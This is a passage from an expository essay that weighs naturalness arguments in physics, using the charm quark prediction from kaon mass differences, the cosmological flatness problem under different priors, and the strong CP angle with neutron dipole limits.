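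$$\Delta m_e \approx \frac{3\alpha}{2\pi}\, m_e \ln\frac{\Lambda}{m_e}$$

The correction now grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff, so it is about 18% of the electron's mass even for a cutoff at the Planck energy. It is also proportional to $m_e$, so the electron's mass is technically natural.

But nobody predicted the positron this way. Paul Dirac predicted it by combining quantum theory with relativity, and experimenters found it in 1932, before Weisskopf did his calculation. Decades later, the physicist Hitoshi Murayama presented the electron as a precedent for the Higgs boson, and Giudice thinks he was the first to do so. *The Utility of Naturalness* (2013) describes how physicists could have reasoned from the small electron mass to much of the standard model, but accepts that physicists in the 1930s and 1940s may not have seen the mass as this kind of problem.

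The energy at which the positron appeared is not evidence for the cutoff argument either. The limit from the electric energy is $m_e/\alpha$, or 137 times the electron's mass, and a positron always has exactly the electron's mass. The positron would therefore be well below the limit however heavy the electron was. The example does show that a real theory removed the need for a cancellation it could have left in place.

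Weisskopf came close to the modern argument. In 1939 he repeated the calculation for a charged particle without spin and found that the corrections to its mass do not cancel. Craig (2022) points out in *Naturalness* that Weisskopf concluded a theory of such particles might need "new features at this critical length", the distance at which the correction becomes as large as the mass. Physicists had not yet discovered such a particle.

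### Charged and neutral pions

The pion, discovered in 1947, is a light particle without spin. The charged pion has a mass of 139.6 MeV and the neutral one 135.0 MeV. The electromagnetic field adds to the mass of the charged pion and hardly affects the neutral one. If both are pointlike up to a cutoff $\Lambda$, the theory gives

$$M_+^2 - M_0^2 = \frac{3\alpha\,\Lambda^2}{4\pi}$$

where $M_+$ is the mass of the charged pion and $M_0$ that of the neutral one. The measured value of the left side is (35.5 MeV)². The factor $3\alpha/4\pi$ is about 0.0017, so the correction reaches the measured value at a cutoff of 850 MeV. With a cutoff of 100 GeV, it would be about 14,000 times too large.

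The rho meson, which like the pion consists of a quark and an antiquark, has a mass of about 770 MeV. At energies around that mass, the pion no longer behaves like a point, and its inner structure weakens the electromagnetic correction. Craig explains that physicists can replace the cutoff with the masses of the rho and a heavier related particle, which gives roughly the measured difference.

The pion is a better test than the electron, because the rho's mass could have violated the limit. If the pion had behaved like a point up to 5,000 MeV, the correction would have been about 35 times the measured difference. However, experimenters found the rho in 1961 without this argument, and *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013) notes that nobody had predicted its mass from the pions. Weisskopf's general warning about spinless particles was right, but physicists made the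 connection only afterwards.

### Two kaons and a missing quark

Kaons are particles that contain a strange quark or its antiquark. A neutral kaon can turn into its antiparticle and back, so the neutral kaons with definite masses are two mixtures of particle and antiparticle, called K-long and K-short after their lifetimes. Their masses differ by only 7 parts in $10^{15}$.

In the 1960s physicists knew of three kinds of quark: up, down and strange. With only these three, the weak force, which causes many radioactive decays, produces a mass difference that grows with the square of the cutoff. Giudice's formula for it is equivalent to

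$$\frac{\Delta m_K}{m_K} = \frac{(G_F\, f_K\, \Lambda \sin\theta_c)^2}{6\pi^2}$$

Here $m_K$ is the kaon's mass and $\Delta m_K$ is the mass difference between K-long and K-short. $G_F$ is the strength of the weak force at low energies, and $f_K$ is a property of the kaon, 114 MeV, that physicists get from its decays. The angle $\theta_c$ describes how readily the weak force turns a strange quark into an up quark, and $\sin\theta_c$ is 0.22. With these numbers, the correction equals the measured difference at a cutoff of about 2 GeV. Craig uses a slightly different numerical factor and gets 3 GeV, so this is a rough estimate. But if the three-quark theory had held up to 80 GeV, the mass of the particle that carries the weak force, the correction would have been more than a thousand times the measured difference.

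A fourth quark, the charm quark, solves the problem. A neutral kaon has to exchange a strange quark for a down quark to become its antiparticle, and it can do so by way of an up quark. The charm quark provides a second route that contributes with the opposite sign. The two contributions would cancel exactly if the up and charm quarks had the same mass. Their masses differ, so a remainder proportional to $m_c^2 - m_u^2$ is left. The charm quark's mass therefore replaces the cutoff, and its measured value, about 1.2 GeV, is below the limit.

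### What physicists knew about charm before 1974

James Bjorken and Sheldon Glashow had proposed and named the charm quark in 1964 for a different reason. Rosner (1998) explains in *The Arrival of Charm* that several physicists wanted the quarks to match the leptons. They knew of four leptons (the electron, the muon and two neutrinos) but only three quarks.

Gaillard (2021) recalls in *Adventures with Particles* that theorists were separately trying to understand why a neutral kaon so rarely decays into two muons. The rate predicted by the existing theory depended on the cutoff and agreed with experiment only if the cutoff was a few GeV. B. L. Ioffe and E. P. Shabalin had found a similarly low cutoff.

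Luciano Maiani arrived at Harvard in November 1969 and began discussing this with Glashow and John Iliopoulos. In *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025), he recalls that they made no progress for some time. By January 1970 they were convinced that the theory of the weak force had to change, and they then saw that the charm quark, which had already been proposed, would suffice. Their paper that year, usually called GIM after their initials, put an upper limit of about 2 GeV on the quark's mass.

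Few people were interested, and Maiani says in an interview, *The Charm of Theoretical Physics (1958-1993)* (2017), that hardly anyone could imagine a further family of particles beyond the strange ones. The case became stronger in 1972 because of an argument that didn't depend on any small number. Theorists showed that the new unified theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces was inconsistent unless the contributions of quarks and leptons balanced. Given the muon and the strange quark, the balance required a fourth quark.

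Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee then worked out what the theory with charm implied for several processes involving kaons. They combined three results:

- The rare decay into two muons showed only that the charm quark was lighter than about 9 GeV.
- The decay into two photons happened at a normal rate, so the up quark had to be much lighter than the charm quark.
- The difference between the K-long and K-short masses then required a charm mass of about 1.5 GeV.

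Gaillard (2002), in *Probing New Physics*, admits that the low value worried them, since nobody had seen such a quark. They "rounded it off" to 2 GeV, until a reader of the draft objected that the calculation gave 1.5. They restored that figure but added a second calculation, which included the quarks' three "colours" (the charges of the strong force) and gave 2 GeV again. The 1.5 GeV figure turned out to be closer to the quark's actual mass. *Kaon and Charm Physics* advises against taking the estimate's accuracy too seriously, because of its approximations.

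Arkady Vainshtein and I. B. Khriplovich had estimated the charm quark's mass at about 1 GeV a year before Gaillard and Lee. Ernest Ma estimated it at about 5 GeV at around the same time as Gaillard and Lee, using the decays into muons and photons. *Comment on calculations of the KL→μμ̄ decay rate in gauge theories* (1976) later concluded that the muon decay sets no useful limit on the charm mass, but that the mass difference does.

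On 11 November 1974 two American teams announced a new particle with a mass of 3.1 GeV, now called the J/ψ. It consists of a charm quark and its antiquark, so each accounts for about half the mass. Judging by Rosner's account, the prediction did little to guide either team. Samuel Ting's group, at Brookhaven, was partly following up a hint in an earlier experiment. Burton Richter's group, at Stanford, was rechecking odd results from its own collider.

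Many physicists at first thought the J/ψ might not be made of a charm quark and its antiquark. According to Appelquist (2024), the charm mass was placed in Gaillard and Lee's range by early spring 1975, but that June Wilczek, Zee and colleagues (1975), in *Weak Interaction Models with New Quarks and Right-Handed Currents*, still thought it far from clear that either main interpretation would survive. Most doubts ended in June 1976, when experimenters found the D meson, which pairs a charm quark with a lighter antiquark.

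### How much of the prediction came from fine-tuning

In *Screams for Explanation*, Hossenfelder says that physicists recognised the electron and the pions as naturalness problems only after finding the new physics. She accepts that naturalness predicted the charm quark, but knows of no other prediction based on it. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) calls this prediction the criterion's biggest achievement and says that Gaillard and Lee used a naturalness argument to compute the charm quark's mass. Giudice says much the same.

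Gaillard's own accounts suggest that this gives the fine-tuning argument too much credit for the 1974 calculation. She and Lee started from a quark whose charge and interactions the theory had already fixed. Only its mass was unknown, and the kaon mass difference depended on that mass, so they could solve for it. Physicists ordinarily find the value of a free parameter this way, and it requires no judgement about whether the three-quark theory would have been improbably fine-tuned.

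The calculation relied on a related assumption, that no other large contribution was cancelling the charm quark's. If there had been such a cancellation, the charm quark could have been heavier. The assumption turned out to be safe. Physicists have since found two more quarks, and the heavier one, the top quark, could have upset the calculation. But Gaillard explains that it contributes little to the kaon mass difference because it interacts only very weakly with the lighter quarks.

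Fine-tuning mattered more before 1970, when the low cutoff gave theorists a reason to think that the three-quark theory would fail at a few GeV and they had no agreed replacement. Wilczek and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the small kaon mass difference was part of what led to the fourth quark. Another part was the near absence of kaon decays such as the one into two muons, which was also a suspiciously small number. The small numbers therefore made a theory that nobody had yet proposed more credible and gave a rough energy for it, but predicting a quark with definite properties required an explicit theory.

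### What one prediction is worth

By a rough calculation, the discovery of charm favours the hypothesis that cutoff arguments are reliable by 9 to 1 over the hypothesis that the calculated energy is irrelevant. Suppose a physicist in 1970 already believed in a fourth quark, because of the analogy with leptons, and gave its mass a log-uniform prior between 1 and 1,000 GeV. The probability of a mass below 2 GeV was then about 10%, which is the argument's chance of success if the calculated energy is irrelevant. If cutoff arguments are reliable, in the sense that new physics appears below the calculated energy nine times out of ten, the chance is 90%.

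A clear failure would be evidence against the arguments, because its probability is 10% if they are reliable and 90% if they are irrelevant. One failure under similar conditions would therefore cancel the evidence from charm. Giudice gives the energy of empty space as an example of a failure. The same reasoning implies that present theories should fail at about 0.003 electronvolts, and they don't. He thinks this case may be different because it involves gravity, and a physicist who agrees should give it less weight.

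The two older examples, the electron and the pions, each add a Bayes factor of less than 9 to 1. A result known in advance can still be evidence, as Barnes argued about likelihoods, but the positron would have been below its limit whatever the electron weighed. People picked out the pions after they knew that the calculation worked, so the Bayes factor for the pions depends on how many similar quantities they would have been willing to use instead, and nobody has a list of those.

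Craig argues more broadly that Weisskopf's reasoning has succeeded repeatedly, because every particle of the electron's general type, including the muon, the tau and all the quarks, has a mass that needs no cancellation. This is true and a good reason to take the argument seriously. But the same symmetry protects all of these masses, so they are closer to one success than to a dozen independent ones.

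Physicists have also made successful predictions from a stronger kind of argument. Gaillard describes how Enrico Fermi's original theory of the weak force broke down at collision energies above about 600 GeV, where the probabilities calculated in the simplest approximation became too large to be possible. No choice of parameter values would have avoided the problem, so something had to change below that energy. Experimenters later found the W and Z particles at around 100 GeV. A fine-tuned theory, in contrast, is consistent with what physicists observe, and the only complaint is that its parameters have to cancel. The success with the W and Z is therefore weak support for fine-tuning arguments.

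### Successes that people remember

Short accounts of naturalness tend to repeat the same three successes. Encyclopedia.pub, a reference site, lists the electron, the pions and the kaons as three correct predictions, although only the kaon case involved a prediction. Alvarez-Gaume (2014) gives the same list in *Braga Lectures* but adds the Higgs boson as "the failed example".

The examples also come from people who could use them to support the criterion. 't Hooft stated it at the end of the 1970s, after the discovery of charm, and according to *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019), a growing number of physicists began to doubt it only around 2013. Anyone looking back from the 1990s for cases where the criterion would have worked already knew how each had turned out.

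Specialists' reviews do record failures, including one by Dirac that both Giudice and Craig discuss. In the 1930s, Dirac noticed that several enormous pure numbers are close to $10^{40}$ or its square. One is the ratio of the electric to the gravitational force between an electron and a proton, and another is the age of the universe in units of a very short atomic time. Dirac thought that such numbers must be connected. Since the universe's age increases, he inferred that gravity must be getting weaker. But if gravity had been as much stronger in the past as he inferred, the Sun would have been hot enough to boil the Earth's oceans when they already contained life.

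Robert Dicke gave a better explanation in 1961. Observers like us need elements that stars make and stars that are still burning, so they can exist only while the age of the universe is roughly in the range that produces Dirac's match. The coincidence is a selection effect and does not require a new law of gravity.

Craig points out that another of Dirac's questions, why the proton is so light compared with the Planck mass, turned out to have a good answer in the theory of the strong force. He concludes that a wrong answer to such a question does not show that the question was a mistake. This is reasonable, but it makes the method's record hard to judge, because only right answers would count.

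The usual lists also omit a success from 1975. Wilczek and colleagues used the kaon mass difference to correctly reject a rival theory in which charm and down quarks had an extra kind of weak interaction with each other. In that theory, the upper limit on the square of the charm mass would have been about a hundred times lower, which they considered unacceptable.

A fairer record would include only predictions that named a particle and an energy in advance. Giudice mentions one that failed. Theorists who allowed no more than 10% tuning had expected evidence of supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner, at LEP2, the collider that preceded the Large Hadron Collider in the same tunnel. LEP2 found no evidence of it. By this standard, the cases in his essay included one success and one failure in 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider had produced any results.

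## The flatness of space

If the standard equations for the expanding universe apply all the way back to its earliest moments, the density of the universe then matched a critical value to about sixty digits. Many cosmologists took this match as a sign of missing physics, and a theory called inflation explains it. A few critics argue that the match was never improbable.

In flat space, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. General relativity also allows space to curve. The angles add up to more than 180 degrees if the curvature is positive, as on a globe, and to less if it is negative. On the largest scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, so a single radius of curvature describes all of it, and a larger radius means flatter space.

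The Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity, connects curvature to expansion:

$$H^2 = \frac{8\pi G}{3}\rho - \frac{kc^2}{a^2}$$

Here $H$ is the rate of expansion, $\rho$ is the density of everything in the universe, $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. The radius of curvature $a$ grows as the universe expands, and $k$ is 1 for positive curvature and −1 for negative curvature. In flat space $k$ is 0 and $a$ measures only the expansion.

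For any rate of expansion, there is one density that makes space flat. Today this critical density is equivalent to about five hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. The density parameter, Ω, is the actual density divided by the critical one, and the equation becomes

$$\Omega - 1 = \frac{kc^2}{a^2H^2}$$

The product $aH$ is the speed at which the radius grows. Gravity reduced that speed for most of the universe's history, so Ω moved away from 1. For roughly the first 50,000 years, most of the density was radiation, which thins out as $1/a^4$ because expansion both spreads the photons and weakens each one. $H^2$ fell in nearly the same proportion, so the departure from flatness grew as $a^2$. Matter thins out only as $1/a^3$, and once it dominated, the departure grew in proportion to $a$. *Introductory Overview of Modern Cosmology* gives the same laws in terms of time: the departure grows as $t$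 under radiation and as $t^{2/3}$ under matter. (In the last few billion years the energy of empty space has sped up the expansion and the departure has shrunk a little, which the estimates below ignore.)

### How flat space is now, and how flat it was

*DESI DR2 Results IV* (July 2026) combines measurements of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang with maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. It finds that 1 − Ω is 0.0021 ± 0.0011, so the density is probably within about 0.4% of critical. The central value would mean a radius of curvature of about 300 billion light years, using the conversion in *It's All Ok* (2025).

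That central value is two standard errors from flat, towards negative curvature, but the hint is not robust. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds a similar hint of 2.4 standard errors, which drops below 2 with a different analysis of the background radiation. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) uses South Pole Telescope data and finds a departure from flatness of 1.0 standard error without DESI and 1.9 with it. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) points out that the Planck satellite's 2018 data, taken alone, favoured positive curvature instead.

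We can run the growth laws backwards from a departure of 0.004 today. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, and matter began to dominate at about $10^{12}$ seconds, when the departure was about $7 \times 10^{-7}$. At one second it was about $10^{-18}$. At $10^{-43}$ seconds, around the Planck time, it was about $10^{-61}$, and physicists don't trust general relativity any earlier than that. Holman (2018), in *How Problematic is the Near-Euclidean Spatial Geometry of the Large-Scale Universe?*, gets $10^{-62}$ from a slightly tighter present limit. The number of digits depends heavily on the starting time.

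### Dicke's puzzle and Guth's answer

Robert Dicke described the puzzle in 1970 and returned to it in 1979 with James Peebles. Helbig (2021), in *Arguments against the flatness problem in classical cosmology*, quotes both passages. Dicke calculated that if the early fireball had expanded 0.1% faster, the universe would now be expanding 3,000 times as fast. If it had expanded 0.1% more slowly, the universe would have reached only three millionths of its present size and then collapsed, before any stars could form. He saw no fundamental reason for such a fine balance. In 1979 he and Peebles wrote that one second after the Big Bang, the balance was accurate to better than 1 part in $10^{14}$.

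At the time, astronomers knew the density only roughly, so Dicke and Peebles were asking why Ω was within about a factor of ten of 1, not why it was within 0.4%.

Helbig found no citation of the 1979 essay from before 1981, when Alan Guth proposed inflation and presented flatness as one of the main problems it would solve. This fits Fowlie's rule of thumb that fine-tuning becomes a pressing problem only when we can easily think of a more natural theory.

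In Guth's theory of inflation, the very early universe went through a burst of accelerating expansion. The energy that drives inflation hardly thins out as space grows, so $H$ stays almost constant while $a$ grows exponentially, and the departure from flatness shrinks as $1/a^2$. Each e-fold of inflation enlarges the universe by a factor of about 2.7, so sixty e-folds enlarge it about $10^{26}$ times and shrink the departure by a factor of about $10^{52}$. If inflation ended at $10^{-33}$ seconds, the departure at that moment must have been less than about $7 \times 10^{-52}$ to satisfy today's limit. A universe that began with a departure of 1 would meet that requirement after sixty e-folds, so its initial density would not need to be finely tuned.

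### A cannonball at Pisa

Holman objects that every relevant universe in this family of models starts out almost exactly flat. As we go back towards the Big Bang, $aH$ grows without limit, so Ω approaches 1 whatever its value today. Even a universe whose density today was a thousandth of the critical density would have matched the critical density to more than fifty digits at the Planck time.

Helbig (2011), in *Is there a flatness problem in classical cosmology?*, compares this to standing at the foot of the Leaning Tower of Pisa as a cannonball drops past. From the ball's speed and acceleration, we could calculate that its speed was extremely close to zero at a certain earlier moment. Nobody would find this puzzling, because at that moment somebody had just let go of the ball at the top.

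The analogy shows that the string of digits is not in itself a sign of anything special, but we could still ask how tall the tower is. For the universe, a comparable question is how many photons there are in a cube whose sides are one radius of curvature long. Ordinary expansion stretches the cube but hardly changes the number, so we don't have to choose a starting time. With today's limit on curvature, the number is more than $10^{90}$. If it had been close to 1, the universe would have been far from flat at the Planck time, and with positive curvature it would have collapsed almost at once. Inflation accounts for the large number by producing nearly all the photons at its end, when the radius was already enormous.

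Holman argues that if we picked the corresponding constant in his equations at random, it would typically make the early universe as flat as ours was, but this depends on how we make the random pick.

### One number under different priors

Evrard and Coles made the choice of prior their main objection. In 1995, Evrard and Coles, in *Getting the Measure of the Flatness Problem*, applied a rule from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who held that a person with minimal information should use a prior that stays the same under any change that leaves the laws of physics the same. They described a universe of matter by two lengths, its size and a fixed length that reflects how much matter it contains. Measuring with a different ruler shouldn't matter, so each length gets a log-uniform prior. In terms of the expansion rate and the density parameter, the prior is then proportional to

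$$\frac{1}{H\,\Omega\,|\Omega - 1|}$$

Close to Ω = 1, this amounts to a log-uniform prior on the departure from flatness. They argued that a uniform prior on Ω is a strong prejudice by comparison.

In *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, Carroll and Tam (2010) instead took their measure from the equations of motion. Physicists can describe a gas by the positions and momenta of its molecules. The equations of motion preserve volume in the space of all possible positions and momenta. This volume, called the Liouville measure, gives the right probabilities for a gas in equilibrium. Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart extended the measure to whole histories of simple universes.

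For small departures from flatness, their measure is proportional to $|\Omega - 1|^{-5/2}$ because, at a given rate of expansion, it is uniform in the cube of the radius of curvature. It therefore gives equal weight to every number of photons in a cube with sides of that length, so the range up to $10^{90}$ gets a billion times the weight of the range up to $10^{81}$.

The measure rises so steeply near Ω = 1 that its total is infinite. Carroll and Tam therefore hold it constant for departures from flatness smaller than some tiny cutoff, then let the cutoff shrink to zero. In that limit, all the probability goes to exactly flat universes. They conclude that the flatness problem, as usually understood, does not exist.

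The table compares these priors at the Planck time. Each prior allows a departure of at most 1, and the lower limits in the last three rows are invented for the example. The last column gives the Bayes factor for a theory that guarantees a departure below $10^{-61}$.

| Prior on the departure from flatness | Probability that it is below $10^{-61}$ | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $10^{-61}$ | $10^{61}$ |
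| Log-uniform, down to $10^{-120}$ | 0.49 | 2 |
| Carroll and Tam's, level below $10^{-62}$ | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Carroll and Tam's, level below $10^{-30}$ | $6 \times 10^{-32}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |

The uniform prior makes our universe look extremely improbable, but how improbable depends on the moment at which we make the density uniform. If we chose one second instead, the probability would be about $10^{-18}$. The other two formulas have the advantage of keeping the same form near Ω = 1 as the universe evolves, but this doesn't determine the probability. The last two rows use the same formula, and their probabilities differ by a factor of more than $10^{31}$ only because it levels off at different points.

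### Probabilities from an infinite total

Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, use whole numbers to illustrate the difficulty. If we count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half the numbers are even. But we could also list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. This list also eventually includes every whole number, but only one in every three entries is even.

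Calculations of the probability of inflation have disagreed in a similar way. Gibbons and Turok, in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, found that the probability of $N$ e-folds falls as $e^{-3N}$, which is about $10^{-78}$ for sixty. Carroll and Tam got 0.99996 for one simple model. Both pairs used the measure of Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart. Schiffrin and Wald trace the disagreement to when each pair imposed the cutoff that made the total measure finite. If we limit the size of universes after inflation, we discard most of those that inflated, because they have become so large. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) uses another cutoff and finds a probability that depends on that choice but isn't exponentially small.

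Schiffrin and Wald also doubt that the Liouville measure gives probabilities at all. It works for a gas because the molecules have had time to mix, but the universe has not on its largest scales. To use it for the universe, we would have to assume that the universe's starting state was picked at random, with the probability of each range of states proportional to its Liouville measure. *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015) likewise finds no known physical justification for this assumption.

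These are good reasons to doubt that flatness is certain. But they don't support the uniform prior, which has no physical justification either. Evrard and Coles admit that their own prior has an infinite total, and suggest using other knowledge, such as the ages of objects in the universe, to make it finite.

Carroll and Tam found that the measure does not favour smooth universes, so the early universe's smoothness, unlike its flatness, still looks finely tuned. Inflation needs a fairly smooth patch of space to begin, and they estimate that among histories that look like ours at later times, fewer than 1 in $10^{66{,}000{,}000}$ were smooth enough early on. Because the equations preserve volume, inflation can't turn a large set of starting states into a small set of later ones. Our universe could still be likely to have come from inflation if some deeper theory favours the patch it needs.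 But anyone who uses the measure to dismiss the flatness problem should accept that it also counts heavily against inflation.

### How long a universe stays nearly flat

Even if every universe starts out flat, we might be surprised to find ours still nearly flat after 13.8 billion years. Cosmologists often compare our universe to a tightrope walker. If we looked in at a random moment, we would expect to see him on the rope or on the ground, not halfway down.

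Helbig argues that the comparison is misleading for a universe that will collapse. Its density parameter, Ω, becomes infinite when the expansion stops, but Ω is large only for a short time around that moment. In a universe containing only matter, Ω is below 10 for 60% of the time between the Big Bang and the final collapse. An observer at a random moment would therefore often find Ω within a factor of ten of 1.

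This answers Dicke and Peebles's original question better than today's version of it. By the same equations, Ω is within 0.004 of 1 for only about 0.01% of such a universe's life. In a 2021 review, Helbig accepts that the arguments may not explain why Ω is within a percent or so of 1.

Our universe will probably expand forever, and Helbig relies on a result by Kayll Lake for that case. In a universe with positive curvature and a cosmological constant, one combination of the densities and the curvature stays constant. Space becomes strongly curved only if the value of this combination is close to 1, and Holman puts it above 3 million for our universe. Helbig takes large values to be typical, so a strongly curved universe would be the finely tuned one. This is another choice of prior, and it has the familiar problem that the range of possible values has no upper limit.

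A short-lived universe also spends most of its life near Ω = 1, so the argument from time doesn't explain why ours has lasted for billions of years. Helbig attributes this to a selection effect, since nobody would be around to observe a universe that collapsed before stars formed. Observers probably need Ω to stay within a factor of ten or so of 1 for billions of years, which corresponds to a departure from 1 of roughly $10^{-59}$ at the Planck time. Most of the sixty digits are therefore a matter of tuning for life, which is a separate question, and present measurements add only two or three more.

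### What inflation gains from flatness

We can estimate how strongly those last digits support inflation without choosing a prior for the Planck time. In 1995 Evrard and Coles thought that Ω was probably between 0.1 and 1.5. A uniform distribution over that range gives a probability of about 0.006 to a value within 0.004 of 1. If inflation guarantees such a value, the later measurements favour inflation over the uniform distribution by about 175 to 1.

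This prediction was risky because observers kept finding only about 30% of the critical density in matter. Many theorists expected more matter to turn up, but most of the missing density turned out to be the energy of empty space. Even so, the factor of 175 is probably too high. Some theorists had built versions of inflation that left space noticeably curved, so the theory didn't quite guarantee flatness. And if the cosmologist had given even 10% credence to a measure like Carroll and Tam's, which makes flatness nearly certain without inflation, the factor would drop to about 10.

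Measurements of flatness could still count against inflation. Each extra e-fold shrinks any departure from flatness by a factor of about 7. If better data confirmed a departure of 0.002, inflation would have had to stop almost as soon as it had made space flat enough. Two more e-folds would have reduced the departure to about 0.00004, far below what DESI can detect.

The pattern of slight unevenness in the early universe is stronger evidence for inflation. According to the theory, inflation stretched tiny quantum fluctuations to cosmic size, and they became the differences in density from which galaxies later grew. Simple versions predict that matter and radiation vary together, that the sizes of the variations follow a bell curve, and that the variations are almost equally strong over short and long distances. Carroll and Tam attribute most cosmologists' belief in inflation to the success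 of these predictions.

The evidence from the fluctuations does not depend on a prior for the early density, and it could have favoured a rival to inflation. If defects in space called cosmic strings had been the main source of the fluctuations, they would have blurred a series of peaks that astronomers see clearly in the background radiation. The nearly equal strength of the fluctuations on all scales is weaker evidence for inflation, because Edward Harrison and Yakov Zeldovich had proposed equal strength around 1970, before the theory of inflation existed. The slight excess that astronomers have since measured on larger scales is stronger evidence, because simple versions of inflation predict it.

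## The strong-force angle that is zero as far as anyone can measure

Physicists could not settle how improbable flat space is, partly because the range of possible values has no limit. An angle avoids this difficulty because its range is one full circle. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, contains an angle that could have any value on the circle, but experiments show that it is within about $10^{-10}$ radians of zero. Nobody knows why, and physicists call this the strong CP problem.

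The operation CP exchanges every particle with its antiparticle (C) and reflects space as a mirror does (P). A law respects CP if it stays the same when we do both. Physicists have known since the 1960s that the weak force doesn't quite respect CP. The strong force seems to respect it, although its equations would allow the force to violate it.

### Where the angle comes from

The gluon field, which carries the strong force, can twist in space and time. In any history of the field, the net number of twists is a whole number $Q$, positive for one handedness and negative for the other. Physicists calculate in quantum theory by adding up contributions from every possible history, and QCD allows them to multiply each contribution by $e^{i\theta Q}$. If θ is zero, this factor is always 1. For almost any other value, a history with one twist gets a different factor from its mirror image, so the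 theory violates CP. Adding a full circle to θ changes nothing because $Q$ is a whole number.

The quark masses can also violate CP. In the equations, a quark's mass is a complex number, with a phase as well as a size. Physicists can remove the phase by redefining the quark's field, but this shifts θ by the same amount. Only the total has physical effects:

$$\bar\theta = \theta + \text{the sum of the phases of the quark masses}$$

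This total is the strong-force angle. *The theory of electric dipole moments* (2026) calls it a legitimate free parameter of the theory, whatever may eventually explain its value.

The quark masses contain a second phase of more than 60 degrees, which causes the CP violation in the weak force. So whatever gives quarks their masses can produce large phases, which makes it stranger that the strong-force angle is so close to zero.

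### Looking for a lopsided neutron

A non-zero angle would give the neutron an electric dipole moment. The neutron has no overall charge, but its quarks are charged, so the centres of its positive and negative charge could lie slightly apart along its spin axis. If we ran a film of such a neutron backwards, the spin would reverse but the charges would stay where they were. The film would show a neutron with its positive end on the wrong side relative to its spin, and no such neutrons exist. A dipole moment would therefore mean that the laws of physics distinguish the two directions of time. By a general theorem, laws that do this also violate CP.

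Experimenters slow neutrons down enough to store them in a container and observe them for about 100 seconds. A magnetic field makes each neutron's spin direction rotate. If the neutron has an electric dipole moment, an electric field makes the rotation slightly faster or slower. The best measurement, which a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland published in 2020, found no dipole moment and put an upper limit on it of $1.8 \times 10^{-26}$ e·cm (the charge of a proton times a distance in centimetres). For a neutron with a dipole moment that large, reversing an electric field of 10,000 volts per centimetre would change the rotation by about one turn in two months. According to *Status of the strong CP problem* (Ai, 2026), the 2020 limit is still the strongest direct limit.

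To convert a measurement of the neutron's electric dipole moment into a limit on the angle, physicists have to calculate how large a dipole moment a given angle would produce. *Clearing up the Strong CP problem* (Benabou, Hook and colleagues, 2025) lists three estimates. *Calculation of neutron electric dipole moment from Lattice QCD* (Blum, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, obtained by solving the equations numerically on a grid.

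| Method | Dipole moment per radian, in $10^{-16}$ e·cm | Limit on the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate theory of pions and neutrons | 3 | $6 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| QCD sum rules, another approximation | 2.4 ± 0.7 | $8 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Earlier grid calculation | 1.5 ± 0.3 | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 2026 grid calculation | 5.0 ± 0.9 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The last result is more than three times the earlier grid result. Ai cautions that it doesn't yet fully account for errors from the grid's spacing and size, or from using quarks heavier than real ones. The usual figure of $10^{-10}$ is still a fair summary.

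Atoms and molecules provide separate checks. *100 years of spin* (2026) gives a limit of $7.4 \times 10^{-30}$ e·cm for mercury atoms, the most precise directly measured for any dipole moment. But the electrons in an atom hide most of the effect, and calculations of what remains disagree. Measurements of a molecule of hafnium and fluorine limit the angle to $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

### How surprising is the zero?

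If every angle is equally likely, the probability that the angle is within $10^{-10}$ radians of zero is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. A theory that guarantees such a small angle would be favored by a Bayes factor of about 30 billion.

Fowlie (2024), in *A cry of distress from Nature?*, counts the strong CP problem among the hints of new physics and explains why particle physicists' usual test, the p-value, would miss it. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the existing theory is true. QCD with an angle of zero fits the neutron data, so the p-value is unremarkable. The penalty for tuning appears only when we average the probability of the data over the angles that QCD allows.

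A selection effect can't explain much of the angle's smallness, since life doesn't seem to need it. Even if life required an angle below 0.01, that would leave the other eight powers of ten unexplained.

The choice of prior matters more. If a physicist gives 1% of her credence to a log-uniform prior with a lower limit of $10^{-40}$ and the rest to the uniform prior, the Bayes factor drops from 30 billion to about 130.

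It is hard to say whether the angle should have a log-uniform prior. By 't Hooft's rule it shouldn't, because the weak force violates CP and so setting the angle to zero would add no symmetry. But the rule was meant to identify parameters that stay small under quantum corrections, and in the standard model the corrections to this angle are tiny. Ai puts them many powers of ten below the present limit. So if the angle starts out small, it stays small without anything having to cancel a large correction, and the only puzzle is why it started out small.

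Redefining the quark fields can move any amount of phase between θ and the quark masses, so it is a little misleading to describe the puzzle as a cancellation between the two, as some physicists do. The large phase in the weak force is a better reason to doubt the log-uniform prior, because it suggests that a deeper theory without a special mechanism would also give the strong-force angle an ordinary value.

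Better experiments can also test the prior. Measuring a constant more precisely once its value is known gives little evidence about which prior was better, but a tighter upper limit can give a lot. In 1977 the limit on the neutron's dipole moment was about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ e·cm, roughly 170 times the present one. If the angle was below the old limit only by accident, with all values in that range equally likely, the chance that it would also satisfy the new limit was 1 in 170. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance was about 93%.

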